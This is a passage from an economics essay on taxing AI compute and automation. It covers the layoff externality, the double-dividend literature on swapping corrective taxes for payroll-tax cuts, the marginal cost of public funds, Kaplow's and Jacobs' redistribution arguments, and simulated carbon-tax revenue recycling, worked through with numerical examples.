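*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) describes a different kind of harm. A company that replaces a worker with AI keeps all the savings, but the worker has less to spend, and most of the lost sales fall on other companies. Each company therefore automates more than would be best for the companies as a group, even if they all foresee the result.

Automating a task reduces workers' spending on the industry's products by ℓ = λ(1 − η)w, where w is the wage for the task, η is the share of lost income that workers recover through new jobs or benefits, and λ is the share of their income that workers spend on the industry's products. With N identical companies, the one that automates the task bears ℓ/N of this loss and its rivals bear the rest, so the best tax on each automated task is ℓ(1 − 1/N).

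In one illustration, AI costs 30 percent of the wage, workers recover 30 percent of their lost income, and they spend half of their income on the industry's products. If the wage for a task is $100, automating it saves the company $70 and costs the industry 0.5 × 0.7 × $100 = $35 in sales. With seven companies in the industry, the one that automates bears $5 of that loss, so the right tax is the $30 borne by the other six.

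One version of the model adds a cost of integrating AI that rises with each additional task a company automates. Companies then automate 65 percent of tasks without the tax and 35 percent with it. Automation raises their profits by $1.63 per job without the tax and by $6.13 with it, provided that the government returns the revenue to them. Workers also keep more of their income under the tax, so both workers and companies gain.

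Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas would rather spend the revenue on displaced workers, partly through retraining. If that raised the share of income they recover from 30 percent to 60 percent, the lost sales would fall from $35 to $20 and the right tax from $30 to about $17. If workers recovered all their lost income, the right tax would be zero. If they moved into better-paid jobs, companies would automate too little and the government should subsidise automation. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas consider that unlikely for now, because displaced workers have usually suffered large and lasting losses of earnings.

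All of this assumes a very simple economy, with one industry, one period and no foreign competition. In the basic version, the owners spend none of their profits on the industry's products, and the problem shrinks if they spend some.

A more serious weakness is that the basic model measures welfare by adding up profits and wages in dollars, which leaves out what customers gain from lower prices. Companies in the model produce as much as before and lower their prices until everything sells, so customers get the same goods for less money. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas acknowledge a similar omission when they discuss AI that raises output. The lost spending would be a clearer harm if it left people and factories idle, which is more likely in a slump.

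Their tax also falls on automated tasks rather than on computing. A $30 tax would double the cost of using AI for a $100 task, from $30 to $60. A compute tax heavy enough to do that would also double the cost of computing for a laboratory that uses AI to look for new drugs and replaces no workers. A tax on training is even less like a tax on automated tasks, because companies can automate more tasks with existing models without paying it.

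A fixed tax is also risky, because economists do not know whether AI will mostly replace workers or make them more productive. Choi and Connell (2026), in *AI Deceleration (or Acceleration) by Taxation*, found that a tax designed for AI that replaces workers causes large losses if AI makes them more productive instead. They propose a rule that taxes automation when real wages fall and subsidises it when real wages rise.

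### The case for a subsidy

Albrecht suggests the best tax on computing may be negative, meaning a subsidy, because computing could benefit people who do not pay for it. Chipmakers may learn from each chip they produce, which makes later chips cheaper for everyone. Like electricity and the steam engine, computing also leads to inventions in many other fields, and the companies that supply it capture only part of those inventions' value. If using a chip for an hour does $1 of harm but brings others $1.40 of benefits, Pigou's reasoning implies a subsidy of 40 cents an hour.

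Albrecht has doubts about this argument himself. Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, may keep most of the gains from its own experience, in which case those gains would not justify a subsidy. He is also wary of anyone who justifies a policy by asserting large effects on others, whether good or bad. He concludes only that the case for a tax is not obvious.

The benefits and the harm from AI may come from different activities. For example, a laboratory can use an existing model to search for drugs without anyone training a more dangerous one. The government could therefore tax the largest training runs and subsidise medical research.

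This answers the argument for a general subsidy but only partly answers the argument for subsidizing advanced models. A better model may find drugs that an existing one would miss, and its developer would collect only part of the value of the longer lives that result. In Jones's table, halving the death rate raises the highest acceptable risk from 4.9 percent to 29 percent when γ is 2. However, a tax that delays a model by 18 days also delays its benefits by only 18 days, whereas a catastrophe would end them permanently.

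### When the first dividend is uncertain or negative

The swap in the earlier example had a gross cost of $1.7 billion and was worthwhile only because the training charge prevented $4 billion of harm. Suppose instead that the charge is equally likely to prevent $4 billion of harm or to add $1 billion, perhaps because developers cut their safety research. The expected first dividend is then $1.5 billion, so the swap loses $200 million on average. If the charge were certain to add $1 billion of harm, the swap would lose $2.7 billion.

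An uncertain first dividend also weakens Goulder's argument for costless swaps, because policymakers may not know whether a compute tax reduces harm. A swap that made people $500 million better off before counting any change in harm would still be a mistake if it added $1 billion of harm.

How much the payroll tax cut matters depends on the harm the charge is meant to reduce. At Jones's value of a life, the charge is worth its $1.7 billion gross cost if it lowers the chance of extinction by just one in two million. Anyone who believes it does should support the swap, and would probably support the charge even without the tax cut. The $1.3 billion saved by cutting the payroll tax is more likely to determine whether the swap is worthwhile when the harm is smaller, as it may be with job loss.

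## Why lower labour taxes usually do not pay for the new tax

In the opening example, the payroll tax cut was worth $1.3 billion more to workers than it cost the government. But the compute tax that paid for the cut would raise prices, so an hour of work would buy less. In *Environmental Levies and Distortionary Taxation*, Bovenberg and de Mooij (1994) showed that in a simple economy this loss is at least as large as the gain from the lower wage tax. They concluded that environmental taxes "typically exacerbate, rather than alleviate, preexisting tax distortions", even if all the revenue goes to cutting taxes on work.

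### What an hour of work buys

Their economy consists of identical workers who divide their time between work and leisure. Labour alone produces a clean good, a harmful good and a fixed amount of public services. The government pays for the services by taxing wages and, if it chooses, the harmful good. Each unit of the harmful good does a little damage to everybody, but workers ignore this when they buy it because their own purchases hardly affect the total.

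If each good costs $1 to produce, the worker's budget is

C + (1 + t)X = (1 − τ)wL

Here C and X are the amounts of the clean and harmful goods she buys, w is her hourly wage and L is the hours she works. The tax on each unit of the harmful good is t, and the tax rate on wages is τ (tau).

A worker decides how much to work based on her real wage after tax, which is her hourly take-home pay divided by the price of what she buys. Fullerton and Metcalf point out that people can buy exactly as much if the government takes half their pay as they can if it doubles all prices. A tax on goods is therefore partly a tax on work, even though it doesn't appear on a payslip. Fullerton and Metcalf say that some early writers on the double dividend overlooked this.

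### The smaller tax base

Suppose the worker earns $1,000 a week and pays 40 percent of it in tax. She spends the remaining $600 on 500 units of the clean good and 100 of the harmful one. The government then taxes the harmful good at 10 cents a unit and uses the revenue to lower her wage tax.

If she kept buying 100 units, she would pay $10 in the new tax, save $10 in wage tax and be no better or worse off. But because the harmful good now costs more, she buys only 90 units and spends more on the clean good. The new tax raises $9, so her wage tax falls by $9. The 10 units she gives up were worth up to 10 cents more to her than their price before the tax, so she loses an average of about 5 cents on each, or 50 cents in all.

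Another 10 cents of tax harms her more than the first 10 cents did. If her purchases fall to 80 units, revenue rises from $9 to $16, which pays for a further $7 wage tax cut. The price increase costs her about $8.50, since she pays an extra 10 cents on each of 80 to 90 units. This step leaves her $1.50 worse off, and she is $2 worse off overall.

A wage tax reduces what a worker can spend on the harmful good and other goods alike, so she can avoid it only by working less. But she can avoid a tax on the harmful good by buying something else. That is the purpose of the tax, but it means the government has to charge a higher rate to raise the same money, and the worker bears the cost.

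So far her hours have stayed the same. Economists measure how hours respond to pay with the uncompensated elasticity of labour supply, which is the percentage increase in hours when the real wage rises by 1 percent and nobody adjusts her income to offset the change. Suppose it is 0.2. Each $1 she loses is a 600th of her spending power, so she works 0.033 percent less and earns 33 cents less. The government loses 40 percent of that, or about 13 cents. It has to recover the 13 cents by taxing her more, so she works a little less again, and so on. Her original $1 loss grows to 1/(1 − 0.133), or about $1.15.

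This is M, the marginal cost of public funds. With ε for the elasticity, the formula is

M = 1 / (1 − ετ/(1 − τ))

Her $2 loss therefore becomes about $2.31 once the government has made up the missing wage tax.

### Adding up the gains and losses

The same result comes out of the accounts that Goulder drew up in 1998, which separate the gain from the tax cut from the loss through higher prices. (He uses M for the excess alone, which would be 0.15 here.) Let X′ be the change in X when the tax goes up by a dollar. It is a negative number, because people buy less. A small rise in t then has three effects, each expressed per dollar of extra tax:

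- Revenue-recycling gain: (M − 1)(X + tX′)
- Tax-interaction loss: (M − 1)X
- Direct cost: t(−X′)

The expression X + tX′ is the extra revenue, minus the tax no longer collected on units that people stop buying. Each dollar replaces a dollar of wage tax, which saves M − 1. The interaction loss is larger than this saving because it depends on X alone. People pay the higher price on everything they still buy, which discourages work just as an equal wage tax would. The direct cost is what people lose on the units they give up, each of which was worth t more to them than it cost to produce.

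Adding these together gives

(M − 1)(X + tX′) − (M − 1)X − t(−X′) = −Mt(−X′)

In the worker's case, each extra cent of tax leads her to buy one unit less. The table shows what one more cent does at three different starting points, in cents a week, if M stays at 1.15:

| Tax already in place | Units she buys | Recycling gain | Interaction loss | Direct cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 15.4 | 15.4 | 0 | 0 |
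| 20 cents | 80 | 9.2 | 12.3 | 20 | −23.1 |
| 40 cents | 60 | 3.1 | 9.2 | 40 | −46.2 |

The first cent of tax causes no net loss, because the recycling gain and the interaction loss cancel and the unit she gives up was worth no more to her than its price. Each later cent does cause a net loss. Anyone who left out the interaction loss would calculate a gain of 15 cents on the first cent of tax and conclude that there was a strong double dividend, at least for a small tax.

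Reducing the harm does not restore the incentive to work either. Everybody benefits from a cleaner environment, however many hours they work, but the cost of achieving it reduces what an hour's pay can buy. The same would be true of a lower risk of an AI catastrophe.

### Why the best tax is lower than the harm

Let D be the harm that each unit does to other people. A small rise in the tax then prevents D(−X′) of harm and costs Mt(−X′), so it is worthwhile as long as Mt is less than D. The best tax is

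t = D/M

With a 40 percent wage tax and a labour supply elasticity of 0.2, M is 1.154. The best tax is the harm divided by M, which is $8.67 for a unit that does $10 of harm and 87 cents for the chip hour that does $1 of harm.

The best tax is below the $10 of harm that each unit does, because giving up a unit also reduces the revenue available for cutting wage taxes. At a tax of $8.67, the last unit given up was worth $8.67 more to its buyer than it cost to produce. With the lost revenue included, giving it up costs society 1.154 times as much, or $10, which equals the harm it would have done. At a tax of $10, giving up the last unit would cost society $11.54 to prevent $10 of harm. McKitrick (2024), in *Second-Best Optimal Emission Pricing*, describes this as a gap between the private and the social cost of cutting pollution. He calls D/M the Sandmo rule, after Agnar Sandmo, who derived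 it in 1975.

The higher M is, the lower the best tax. If the wage tax were 50 percent instead of 40, M would be 1.25 and the best tax on $10 of harm would be $8. Fullerton and Metcalf cite a figure of $1.35 per dollar for the American income tax, which would lower the best tax to $7.41. McKitrick points out that two countries facing the same harm from carbon dioxide should therefore charge different prices for it if their tax systems differ. The same would apply to countries that share the risk from a training run.

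Pearce and others presented high estimates of the damage done by existing taxes as a reason to adopt new environmental ones, an argument that made carbon taxes popular. A companion paper, *Environmental taxes and labor-market distortions* (Bovenberg and de Mooij, 1994), concludes that such estimates weaken the case. A higher M makes each dollar of wage tax cut more valuable, but it also increases the interaction loss, which applies to a larger amount.

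A high M remains a good reason not to waste the revenue. If the government sends the money out in equal payments, the recycling gain disappears and the interaction loss stays. Even the first cent of tax then causes a loss, so the tax is worthwhile only if the use of compute does enough harm. Suppose chip time costs $3 an hour and a 1 percent rise in its price reduces its use by 1 percent. With M at 1.154, a small tax would be worthwhile only if each hour did more than about 46 cents of harm. The true threshold would be somewhat higher, because people who receive a payment have less need to work. This matters for proposals like Yang's, which would spend the revenue of a compute tax on a universal basic income.

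A legal limit on training could have the same flaw. If a government capped the total computing used for training and gave developers free permits, the price of AI would rise much as it would under a tax, but the permit holders would keep the extra money. Fullerton and Metcalf call this money a scarcity rent. They argue that a pollution tax collects it for the government, which can at most use it to offset the extra production costs the tax created. If the government auctioned the permits and used the proceeds to cut wage taxes, it would recover the recycling gain.

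### Computing as an input

Few people buy computing for its own sake. Developers use it to make AI models, which other companies use to make software, insurance or medicines. The companion paper also covers inputs of this kind. It models firms that combine labour, capital and a polluting input such as energy, in a small country that trades at world prices.

If the government taxes the input, firms use less of it, and each worker produces less. Capital and energy can go elsewhere if they earn less, but workers cannot, so the whole tax lowers wages. At first, the cut in the wage tax exactly offsets this loss, but it no longer does as the input tax rises and firms use less of the input. The result is the same as for the harmful good, except that the worker is paid less instead of facing higher prices.

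A tax on computing would probably both raise prices and lower wages. A hospital that pays more for AI that reads scans might charge patients more. It might also use the AI less, so its radiologists would get through fewer scans and the hospital could not afford to pay them as much. Either way, an hour of the radiologists' work would buy less.

A $10 billion tax is 0.1 percent of $10 trillion in wages, so the rise in prices would have a tiny effect on any one worker, and nobody would leave a job over it. The payroll tax cut is just as small, so an analysis that counts the cut as a gain also has to count the rise in prices as a loss.

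Leading developers may be spending roughly $100 billion a year on computing for training. This example assumes that a 10 percent tax on that spending reduces their use by 10 percent, that the whole cost reaches prices or wages, and that M is 1.154. The tax raises $9 billion. Using it to cut the payroll tax gains about $1.4 billion, but the interaction loss is about $1.5 billion and the direct cost is $500 million. The swap therefore costs about $600 million before counting any reduction in harm. Leaving out the interaction loss would make the swap appear to gain about $900 million. The opening example assumed a gross cost of $1.7 billion, which would require developers to respond about three times as strongly.

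If developers responded only a tenth as strongly, the cost would fall to about $60 million, but they would also cut their use of computing by only 1 percent. Bovenberg and de Mooij see a basic conflict here, since the more a tax reduces the harmful activity, the worse it is at raising money.

It is less safe to assume that the whole cost of the tax reaches prices or wages when the tax is on training rather than energy, because a training tax does not raise the cost of producing each answer. Over time, developers have to recover the cost from customers or train less. The more of it their investors or chip suppliers absorb instead, the smaller the interaction loss.

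### Replies to Bovenberg and de Mooij

In *Second-Best Pollution Taxes*, Fullerton (1996) clarified Bovenberg and de Mooij's result by pointing out that a wage tax is equivalent to a uniform tax on everything people buy. When Bovenberg and de Mooij leave the clean good untaxed, they are choosing to collect that uniform tax from wages. Their result is therefore about the difference between the taxes on the clean and dirty goods.

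Suppose the government replaces the 40 percent wage tax with a sales tax of two-thirds on all goods. The worker takes home her full $1,000, but it buys only what $600 bought before. The special tax rises by two-thirds, from $8.67 to $14.44, and so does the amount people would pay to avoid the harm, from $10 to $16.67. If the harmful good costs $30 to produce, it also bears $20 of sales tax, for a total tax of $34.44. That total is more than twice the harm, but nobody's choices have changed, and the special tax is still the harm divided by 1.154.

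Fullerton was therefore right that the total tax on a harmful good can exceed the harm. So a government that charges a general sales tax on AI subscriptions should not count that tax towards a corrective tax, because the sales tax also falls on harmless products.

Jaeger's reply, *On the Double Dividend of Environmental Taxation* (1997), was more hostile and accused Bovenberg and de Mooij of an algebraic error. Workers pay the pollution tax out of after-tax wages, so with a 40 percent wage tax, they have to earn $16.67 to pay a $10 pollution tax. Jaeger considered $16.67 the effective rate and argued that the tax should be $6, which would make the effective rate $10. In his view, Bovenberg and de Mooij found a benefit in going below $10 because this moved the tax towards the right level.

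However, the harm is also measured in take-home pay. At a 40% tax rate, someone who would give up $10 of take-home pay to avoid the harm is giving up $16.67 of pre-tax earnings. If both figures are converted to pre-tax earnings, the best tax is still below the harm.

Jaeger also gave an example in which two goods cost $100 each to produce, one of them does $20 of harm, and the marginal cost of public funds is 1.25. He calculated that the best taxes are $25 on the clean good and $45 on the harmful one. The difference is $20, the same as the harm, so the existing taxes appear not to reduce the corrective tax.

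The example depends on Jaeger's assumption that a 1 percent rise in a good's price reduces purchases by 1 percent, so people spend the same total amount whatever the prices are. If all goods are like these two, people also work the same hours whatever their real wage, and Bovenberg and de Mooij would not expect a reduction either. If purchases fall by 2 percent instead, people do work less when prices rise. Jaeger's own formula then puts the difference at $17.78, which is less than the harm and so supports the result he was disputing.

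Jaeger (2009) puts the point more carefully in a later paper, *The Welfare Effects of Environmental Taxation*. He argues that the measured harm changes when other taxes change, so it is a poor benchmark. He instead compares the best tax with what it would be if the government didn't need distorting taxes, and finds that the best tax generally rises as the government needs more revenue. He considers this consistent with the earlier results after accounting for the choice of which good to leave untaxed.

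There is still no strong double dividend in the simple economy. Ignoring the harm, the way to raise revenue that leaves people best off is to tax both goods at the same rate, which is equivalent to taxing wages. A special tax on one good must therefore leave people worse off if the reduction in harm is not counted. This holds whichever good is left untaxed and however the harm is measured.

Metcalf (2000), in *Environmental Levies and Distortionary Taxation*, objects to the focus on tax rates. When a government needs more revenue, the best pollution tax falls, but higher taxes overall also lead people to work and buy less, which reduces pollution. In one of his examples, a 10 percent increase in the revenue requirement reduces work by 1.5 percent and pollution by 1 percent, even though the special tax on the harmful good is slightly lower.

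Metcalf rightly warns against judging a policy by its tax rate, but his point has little bearing on compute taxes. His result is for a government that raises more revenue in total, whereas using a compute tax to cut the payroll tax leaves total revenue unchanged. Pollution also falls when the economy shrinks, but the danger from AI may not. If people work 1.5 percent less but developers still train the same models, the country is not much safer.

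### What could bring the second dividend back

The interaction loss equals (M − 1)X only if the taxed good is an average substitute for leisure. People work much less when some goods become more expensive, but hardly change their hours, or even work more, when the price rises on goods they enjoy in their free time. Goulder allows for this by multiplying the loss by a factor φ (phi), which is 1 for an average good and less than 1 for a weak substitute for leisure. If φ is low enough, the tax swap can produce a gain even before counting reduced harm.

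For AI, φ depends on how people use it. A tax on AI companions or video generators would make leisure less attractive, so it might have a low φ. A tax on AI that helps people do their jobs lowers what they can earn in an hour, so it probably has a high φ. If φ were 0.8 for computing as a whole and the other figures were the same as in the training example, the second dividend would be largest at a tax of about 2.6 percent and would disappear at about 5 percent. A 10 percent tax would still have a gross cost. A low φ would also justify a small tax on computing even if AI did no harm.

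Bovenberg and de Mooij also assume that the harm does not affect how much people want to work or how much they produce. This is reasonable for a spoiled view, and perhaps for a small risk of extinction, but less reasonable for cyberattacks that shut down offices and factories. If a tax on computing prevented some of those attacks, workers would produce and earn more, and the government would collect more wage tax. Part of the first dividend would then offset the interaction loss.

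If people worked the same hours when their real wage fell, M would be 1 and the best tax would equal the full harm. If they worked more, M would be below 1 and the best tax would exceed the harm. Goulder noted in 1994 that a best tax below the harm and a failed strong dividend usually go together. But when M is 1, the strong dividend fails even though the best tax equals the harm, because the gross cost of a small rise in the tax is t(−X′), which is still above zero for any tax already in place.

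Other assumptions are that everyone who wants work at the going wage can find it, that no company earns more than it needs to stay in business, and that the wage tax exists only to raise money, not to redistribute income from rich to poor. Real economies depart from all three, in ways that sometimes favour the swap and sometimes do not.

The starting point matters just as much. In the simple economy, the government taxes everything equally before it introduces the special tax, so t starts at zero. If it had been subsidising the harmful good, t would start below zero and the formula −Mt(−X′) would give a gain. With a subsidy of 20 cents a unit and M at 1.154, a slight cut in the subsidy would produce a gain of about 23 cents for each unit people stopped buying, even if the good did no harm.

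## What changes if labour taxes exist to redistribute income

In Bovenberg and de Mooij's simple economy, the wage tax discourages work, and its only benefit is the money it raises. A government that wanted only money could avoid discouraging work by charging every adult the same fixed amount. A yearly bill of roughly $6,500 would raise as much as American payroll taxes do, and people couldn't reduce it by working less. Governments don't tax this way because someone with no income would owe as much as a billionaire.

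Governments therefore accept the damage from wage taxes in order to collect more from people who earn more. Bovenberg and de Mooij left out the benefit of this redistribution because they assumed that all workers are identical. Identical workers would prefer the fixed bill, so the assumption removes the main reason for taxing wages. De Mooij later made this objection to the standard analysis himself in *Pigou meets Mirrlees* (Jacobs and de Mooij, 2015). The title refers to James Mirrlees, who in 1971 worked out how a government should tax people when it can see their earnings but not their abilities.

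### Two earners and a compute tax

Suppose an economy has a low earner who makes $20,000 a year and a high earner who makes $180,000. The government taxes both at 40 percent and pays each $40,000, so the low earner has $52,000 to spend and the high earner has $148,000. As Korinek and Lockwood note, equal payments make a flat tax progressive.

The government now introduces a compute tax that raises $2,000, or 1 percent of what the two earners spend. The earners also lose another $100 because they give up some AI services. If this $2,100 burden is split in proportion to spending, the low earner loses $546 and the high earner $1,554. The tax also reduces the harm AI does, which is worth $55 to each of them, or $110 in all.

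By the previous section's reasoning, this tax costs slightly more than the harm it prevents. If people's hours respond to pay as they did there, M is again 1.154, so the $100 loss counts as $115.

### Kaplow's argument

Louis Kaplow, an economist at Harvard Law School, would say the tax fails only because of how the government uses the money. In *On the (Ir)Relevance of Distribution and Labor Supply Distortion to Government Policy* (2004), he proposes pairing each policy with a change in income tax that leaves every income group as well off as before. If money is left over, the policy is worthwhile.

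In the example, the government could cut the tax rate by 0.63 percentage points and raise each payment by $365. The low earner gets $126 from the rate cut and $365 in cash, a total of $491, which equals the $546 loss minus the $55 benefit of reduced harm. The high earner gets $1,134 from the rate cut and $365 in cash, a total of $1,499, which also equals that earner's net loss.

Neither has a reason to work more or less. They keep 60.63 cents of each extra dollar instead of 60, but their living costs rise by 1.05 percent, so an hour's work buys as much as before. The adjustment costs $1,990 and the government has $10 left, which is the $110 of harm prevented minus the $100 cost of preventing it. If the tax had prevented only $90 of harm, the government would have been $10 short.

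This test does not depend on M. The government should raise the compute tax until the last hour of computing given up is worth as much to people as the harm it would have done, so the right tax on a chip hour that does $1 of harm is $1, not 87 cents. *Optimal Control of Externalities in the Presence of Income Taxation* (Kaplow, 2012) finds that setting all such taxes equal to the harm can make some people better off and nobody worse off.

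The two analyses differ because everyone in Bovenberg and de Mooij's economy gets the same benefit from reduced harm, but people who earn more pay more for it. Among people with different incomes, this would shift resources from high earners to low earners, and it discourages work as any such shift does. Kaplow argues that many studies of environmental taxes count the lost work but ignore the redistribution that causes it. His tax adjustment charges people according to the benefit they receive. In the example, this makes each payment $55 smaller than it would be if reduced harm were worth nothing.

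### Lower rates, wage credits or cash

The government could spend the $2,000 in other ways. The table assumes that hours rise by 0.2 percent for each 1 percent rise in what an hour's work buys. Its second and third columns include the benefit of reduced harm but not the revenue in the last column, which the government could spend or, if negative, would have to recover.

| Use of the $2,000 | Low earner | High earner | Revenue from changes in work |
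|---|---|---|---|
| Cut the tax rate by 1 point | −$291 | +$301 | about +$100 |
| Add 10 percent to the low earner's wages | +$1,509 | −$1,499 | about +$40 |
| Pay each person $1,000 | +$509 | −$499 | about −$170 |
| Kaplow's adjustment | $0 | $0 | $0, with $10 left over |

The rate cut brings in the most extra revenue, but the $100 in the last column isn't a second dividend, because it depends on a trade the government could have made without a compute tax. Compared with Kaplow's adjustment, the government withholds $365 from each person and uses it to cut the tax rate by another 0.37 points. Even if it shares out the extra revenue equally, the low earner is about $250 worse off than under Kaplow's adjustment and the high earner about $345 better off. The rate cut is better only if an extra dollar for the low earner matters less than about 1.4 times as much as an extra dollar for the high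 earner.

The gain in work also depends on the $40,000 payments losing value as prices rise. If the government raised them by 1 percent to match prices, it could afford to cut the labour tax rate by only 0.6 points. An hour's work would then buy slightly less than before the compute tax, which is the result Bovenberg and de Mooij found. The United States adjusts Social Security benefits for inflation, so part of the apparent gain would disappear there too.

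A credit on low wages helps the low earner and encourages work. But the American version, the earned-income tax credit, shrinks as income rises, by about 16 or 21 cents per dollar for families with children, which discourages work among people in the middle. The two-person example leaves these people out, so it overstates the credit's appeal. The credit also gives nothing to people without jobs. If labour has lost most of its value, tying payments to work makes sense only if working benefits people in ways they don't take into account, according to research that Korinek and Lockwood cite.

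At realistic sizes, the choice of how to return the revenue matters more for fairness than for decisions to work. The 10 percent training tax discussed earlier would raise about $7.5 billion after subtracting lost receipts from other taxes. Using that money to cut the payroll tax would save $15 a year on a $20,000 wage and $135 on a $180,000 wage, provided that employers pass on their half of the cut. Equal payments would be about $22 per American, so a single worker earning less than about $29,000 would prefer the cash. Adding the money to the earned-income credit would give each of its roughly 24 million recipients about $310 more a year.

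### Why M can be 1

Kaplow's argument works even if the existing income tax is a poor one. Jacobs and de Mooij instead assume that the government has already chosen the tax rate and the payment that it considers best. A slightly higher rate would then do as much harm by discouraging work as good by redistributing income, because otherwise the government would have chosen a different rate. Another dollar of revenue therefore costs society exactly one dollar, so M is 1 and the corrective tax needs no reduction.

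Jacobs (2018), in *The marginal cost of public funds is one at the optimal tax system*, gives a formula that also covers other cases:

M = (1 − ξ) / (1 − e)

Here e is the excess burden of collecting a little more through the wage tax, per dollar that the increase would raise if nobody changed their hours, and ξ (xi) is the value of the resulting redistribution, also per dollar. In the two-person economy, e is 13.3 cents. The value of ξ depends on how much more a dollar matters to the low earner:

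| Value of a dollar to the low earner, relative to the high earner | ξ | M | Best tax on $1 of harm, other things equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.15 | $0.87 |
| 1.4 | 0.133 | 1 | $1.00 |
| 2 | 0.267 | 0.85 | $1.18 |

The first row is the standard analysis, which gives redistribution no value. In the last row, a 40 percent tax redistributes too little, so raising more revenue through it would be good in itself.

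M is 1 only if the government can adjust both the tax rate and the equal payment, or a substitute for that payment. Jacobs suggests that general tax credits and exemptions can serve as substitutes, since governments change them often. They are imperfect substitutes because many are worth nothing to people who owe no income tax. M may also differ from 1 if markets fail in other ways, for instance if people who want to work are left unemployed.

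Even when M is 1, the best tax may not equal the harm. With a flexible income tax, Jacobs and de Mooij must also assume that working longer hours does not change how people would divide a given budget between AI and other things, or how much they value reduced harm. With a flat tax, rich and poor must also spend the same share of their budgets on AI, and extra income must not lead people to work less. If mostly high earners bought AI, a government limited to a flat income tax might set the compute tax above the harm in order to redistribute income.

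Part of the disagreement is about how to define M. The usual measure ignores the tax revenue the government gains or loses when people with more money work less or spend more. Jacobs points out that M can therefore change from below 1 to above 1 when a government collects the same tax on spending instead of wages, although nobody's situation has changed. His measure includes these revenue effects, which removes the problem. The two measures agree in the example because a cash payment there doesn't affect how much people work.

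Jacobs and de Mooij's results also conflict with McKitrick's conclusion that countries with different tax systems should charge different prices for the same harm. If Denmark taxes wages more than the United States because Danes care more about equality, the higher tax is no reason for Denmark to charge less for carbon or computing.

### When the tax system is not the best one

Few people believe the American tax system is the best possible by any standard. Jacobs and de Mooij mention the economist Gary Becker's argument that political competition uses up every opportunity to win votes by redistributing income. On that view, M would be 1 because any further change would lose politicians as much support as it gained them. That would make the tax system politically stable, but it wouldn't show that an extra dollar of revenue costs the public a dollar. Jacobs and de Mooij accept that the politically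 stable system can differ from the one that is best for the public.

If taxes redistribute more than they should, M is above 1, and much of the earlier argument applies again. Cutting the payroll tax is then better than sending out cash, and the best compute tax is somewhat below the harm. If taxes redistribute too little, both conclusions reverse. Jacobs therefore argues that an economist who insists that M must be above 1 is revealing a political preference, and that policy analysts should preferably avoid such judgments. He was on a working group whose advice led the Dutch government to set M at 1 when it evaluates public projects. By contrast, a well-known evaluation of the Perry Preschool programme, an early-education experiment in Michigan, added 50 cents to the cost of each dollar spent.

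Some taxes are wasteful whatever one thinks of redistribution. Kaplow mentions tax systems that treat similar assets differently or favour certain fringe benefits, as well as the costs of administration and evasion. Replacing such a tax with a compute tax could produce a real gain, Goulder's intermediate form of the double dividend. But the government could usually fix such flaws without a compute tax, and a general cut in the payroll rate would not remove them.

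A government that can fine-tune the tax on every income group, as Kaplow's approach requires, could presumably have improved the tax system already. Whatever stopped it may also stop the adjustment he proposes. Jacobs adds that governments seldom make such adjustments when they introduce new policies. Even a willing government could not compensate everyone. If a programmer and a plumber earn the same amount but the programmer spends far more on AI, no income tax change can fully compensate the programmer without overcompensating the plumber. Kaplow accepts this limit but sees no reason to expect it to make the right corrective tax systematically higher or lower.

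Gahvari (2014), in *Second-Best Pigouvian Taxation*, doubts that economists can always separate the corrective part of a tax from its effects on work and redistribution, because people's choices about work and spending are linked to the harm. For a compute tax, comparing complete policy packages, including who gains and loses, is therefore safer than arguing over whether the rate is above or below the harm.

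### What survives on both views

Neither view supports a general strong double dividend. In the two-person economy, Kaplow's adjustment would cost $2,100 if reduced harm were worth nothing, but the compute tax raises only $2,000. If the government has already chosen the best taxes it can, no tax swap will help unless it reduces harm. The case for a compute tax still depends mainly on the harm it prevents.

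The two views disagree only slightly about the rate. The gap between 87 cents and $1 is trivial compared with the uncertainty about the harm.

Giving AI developers free training permits remains a poor choice on both views, but for different reasons. In the standard analysis, the government gives up revenue it could have used to cut wage taxes. If M is 1, that loss is no longer an inefficiency, but the money still goes to the developers' owners, who are mostly richer than average. A government could correct this transfer by taxing the windfall directly.

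Goulder's definition of the weak double dividend compares costs regardless of who bears them, and on that definition cutting the payroll tax beats equal payments. Once redistribution counts, either use of the revenue can be better, so the weak double dividend no longer always holds. The earlier threshold of about 46 cents of harm per chip hour, for a small compute tax that funds equal payments, comes entirely from M being above 1. If M is 1, the threshold falls to zero, and Yang's plan to spend the revenue on a basic income is no less efficient than cutting the payroll tax.

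## What carbon taxes with recycled revenue have shown

Most economists who have tested the double dividend have simulated carbon taxes in computer models of whole economies. A smaller number have studied places where a government taxed pollution and cut another tax. A simulation can compare the same carbon tax with and without a tax cut, which no country can do, but its results are only as reliable as its assumptions.

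### Simulated swaps

Economists usually estimate the effects of a carbon tax with a computable general equilibrium model, a large set of equations for how households and industries respond to prices. A computer finds the prices at which supply equals demand in every market, first without the new tax and then with it, and economists compare the two results.

Lans Bovenberg and Lawrence Goulder built an early model of the US economy. In *Costs of Environmentally Motivated Taxes in the Presence of Other Taxes*, they replaced part of the income tax with a tax on petrol or on the energy content of fuels. Either swap usually left people worse off before counting any environmental benefit. Their 1996 paper, *Optimal Environmental Taxation in the Presence of Other Taxes*, found that the best carbon tax is generally lower than the harm from emissions, as in the simple economy described earlier. They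 thought earlier studies might have seriously overstated the best rate by ignoring existing taxes.

Barrage (2020), in *Optimal Dynamic Carbon Taxes in a Climate–Economy Model with Distortionary Fiscal Policy*, found that the best carbon tax was 8 to 24 percent lower than it would be if the government could raise money without distorting anything. Under the simple rule that the best tax is the harm divided by M, that range corresponds to an M between about 1.09 and 1.32, so the 1.154 in the earlier examples is not unusual.

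Goulder and Hafstead (2013), in *Tax Reform and Environmental Policy*, simulated an American carbon tax that starts at $10 a ton in 2013 and rises by 5 percent a year to about $37 in 2040. It lowers total emissions over the period by 35 percent. The table shows what the tax costs, leaving out any benefit to the climate:

| Use of the revenue | Loss of GDP, 2013–2040 | Welfare loss per dollar raised | Welfare loss per ton avoided |
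|---|---|---|---|
| Equal payments | 0.56% | 73 cents | $52 |
| Lower personal income tax, with some firms exempt | 0.40% | 61 cents | $42 |
| Lower personal income tax | 0.33% | 53 cents | $39 |
| Lower personal and corporate tax | 0.30% | 46 cents | $34 |
| Lower corporate tax | 0.24% | 32 cents | $24 |

The weak double dividend clearly holds, since every tax cut does better than returning the revenue as equal payments, but the strong form fails. In this model, raising another dollar wastes 17 cents through the personal income tax and 77 cents through the corporate tax. Even cutting the corporate tax doesn't fully offset the carbon tax's cost, so the intermediate form fails too, at least for the taxes tested.

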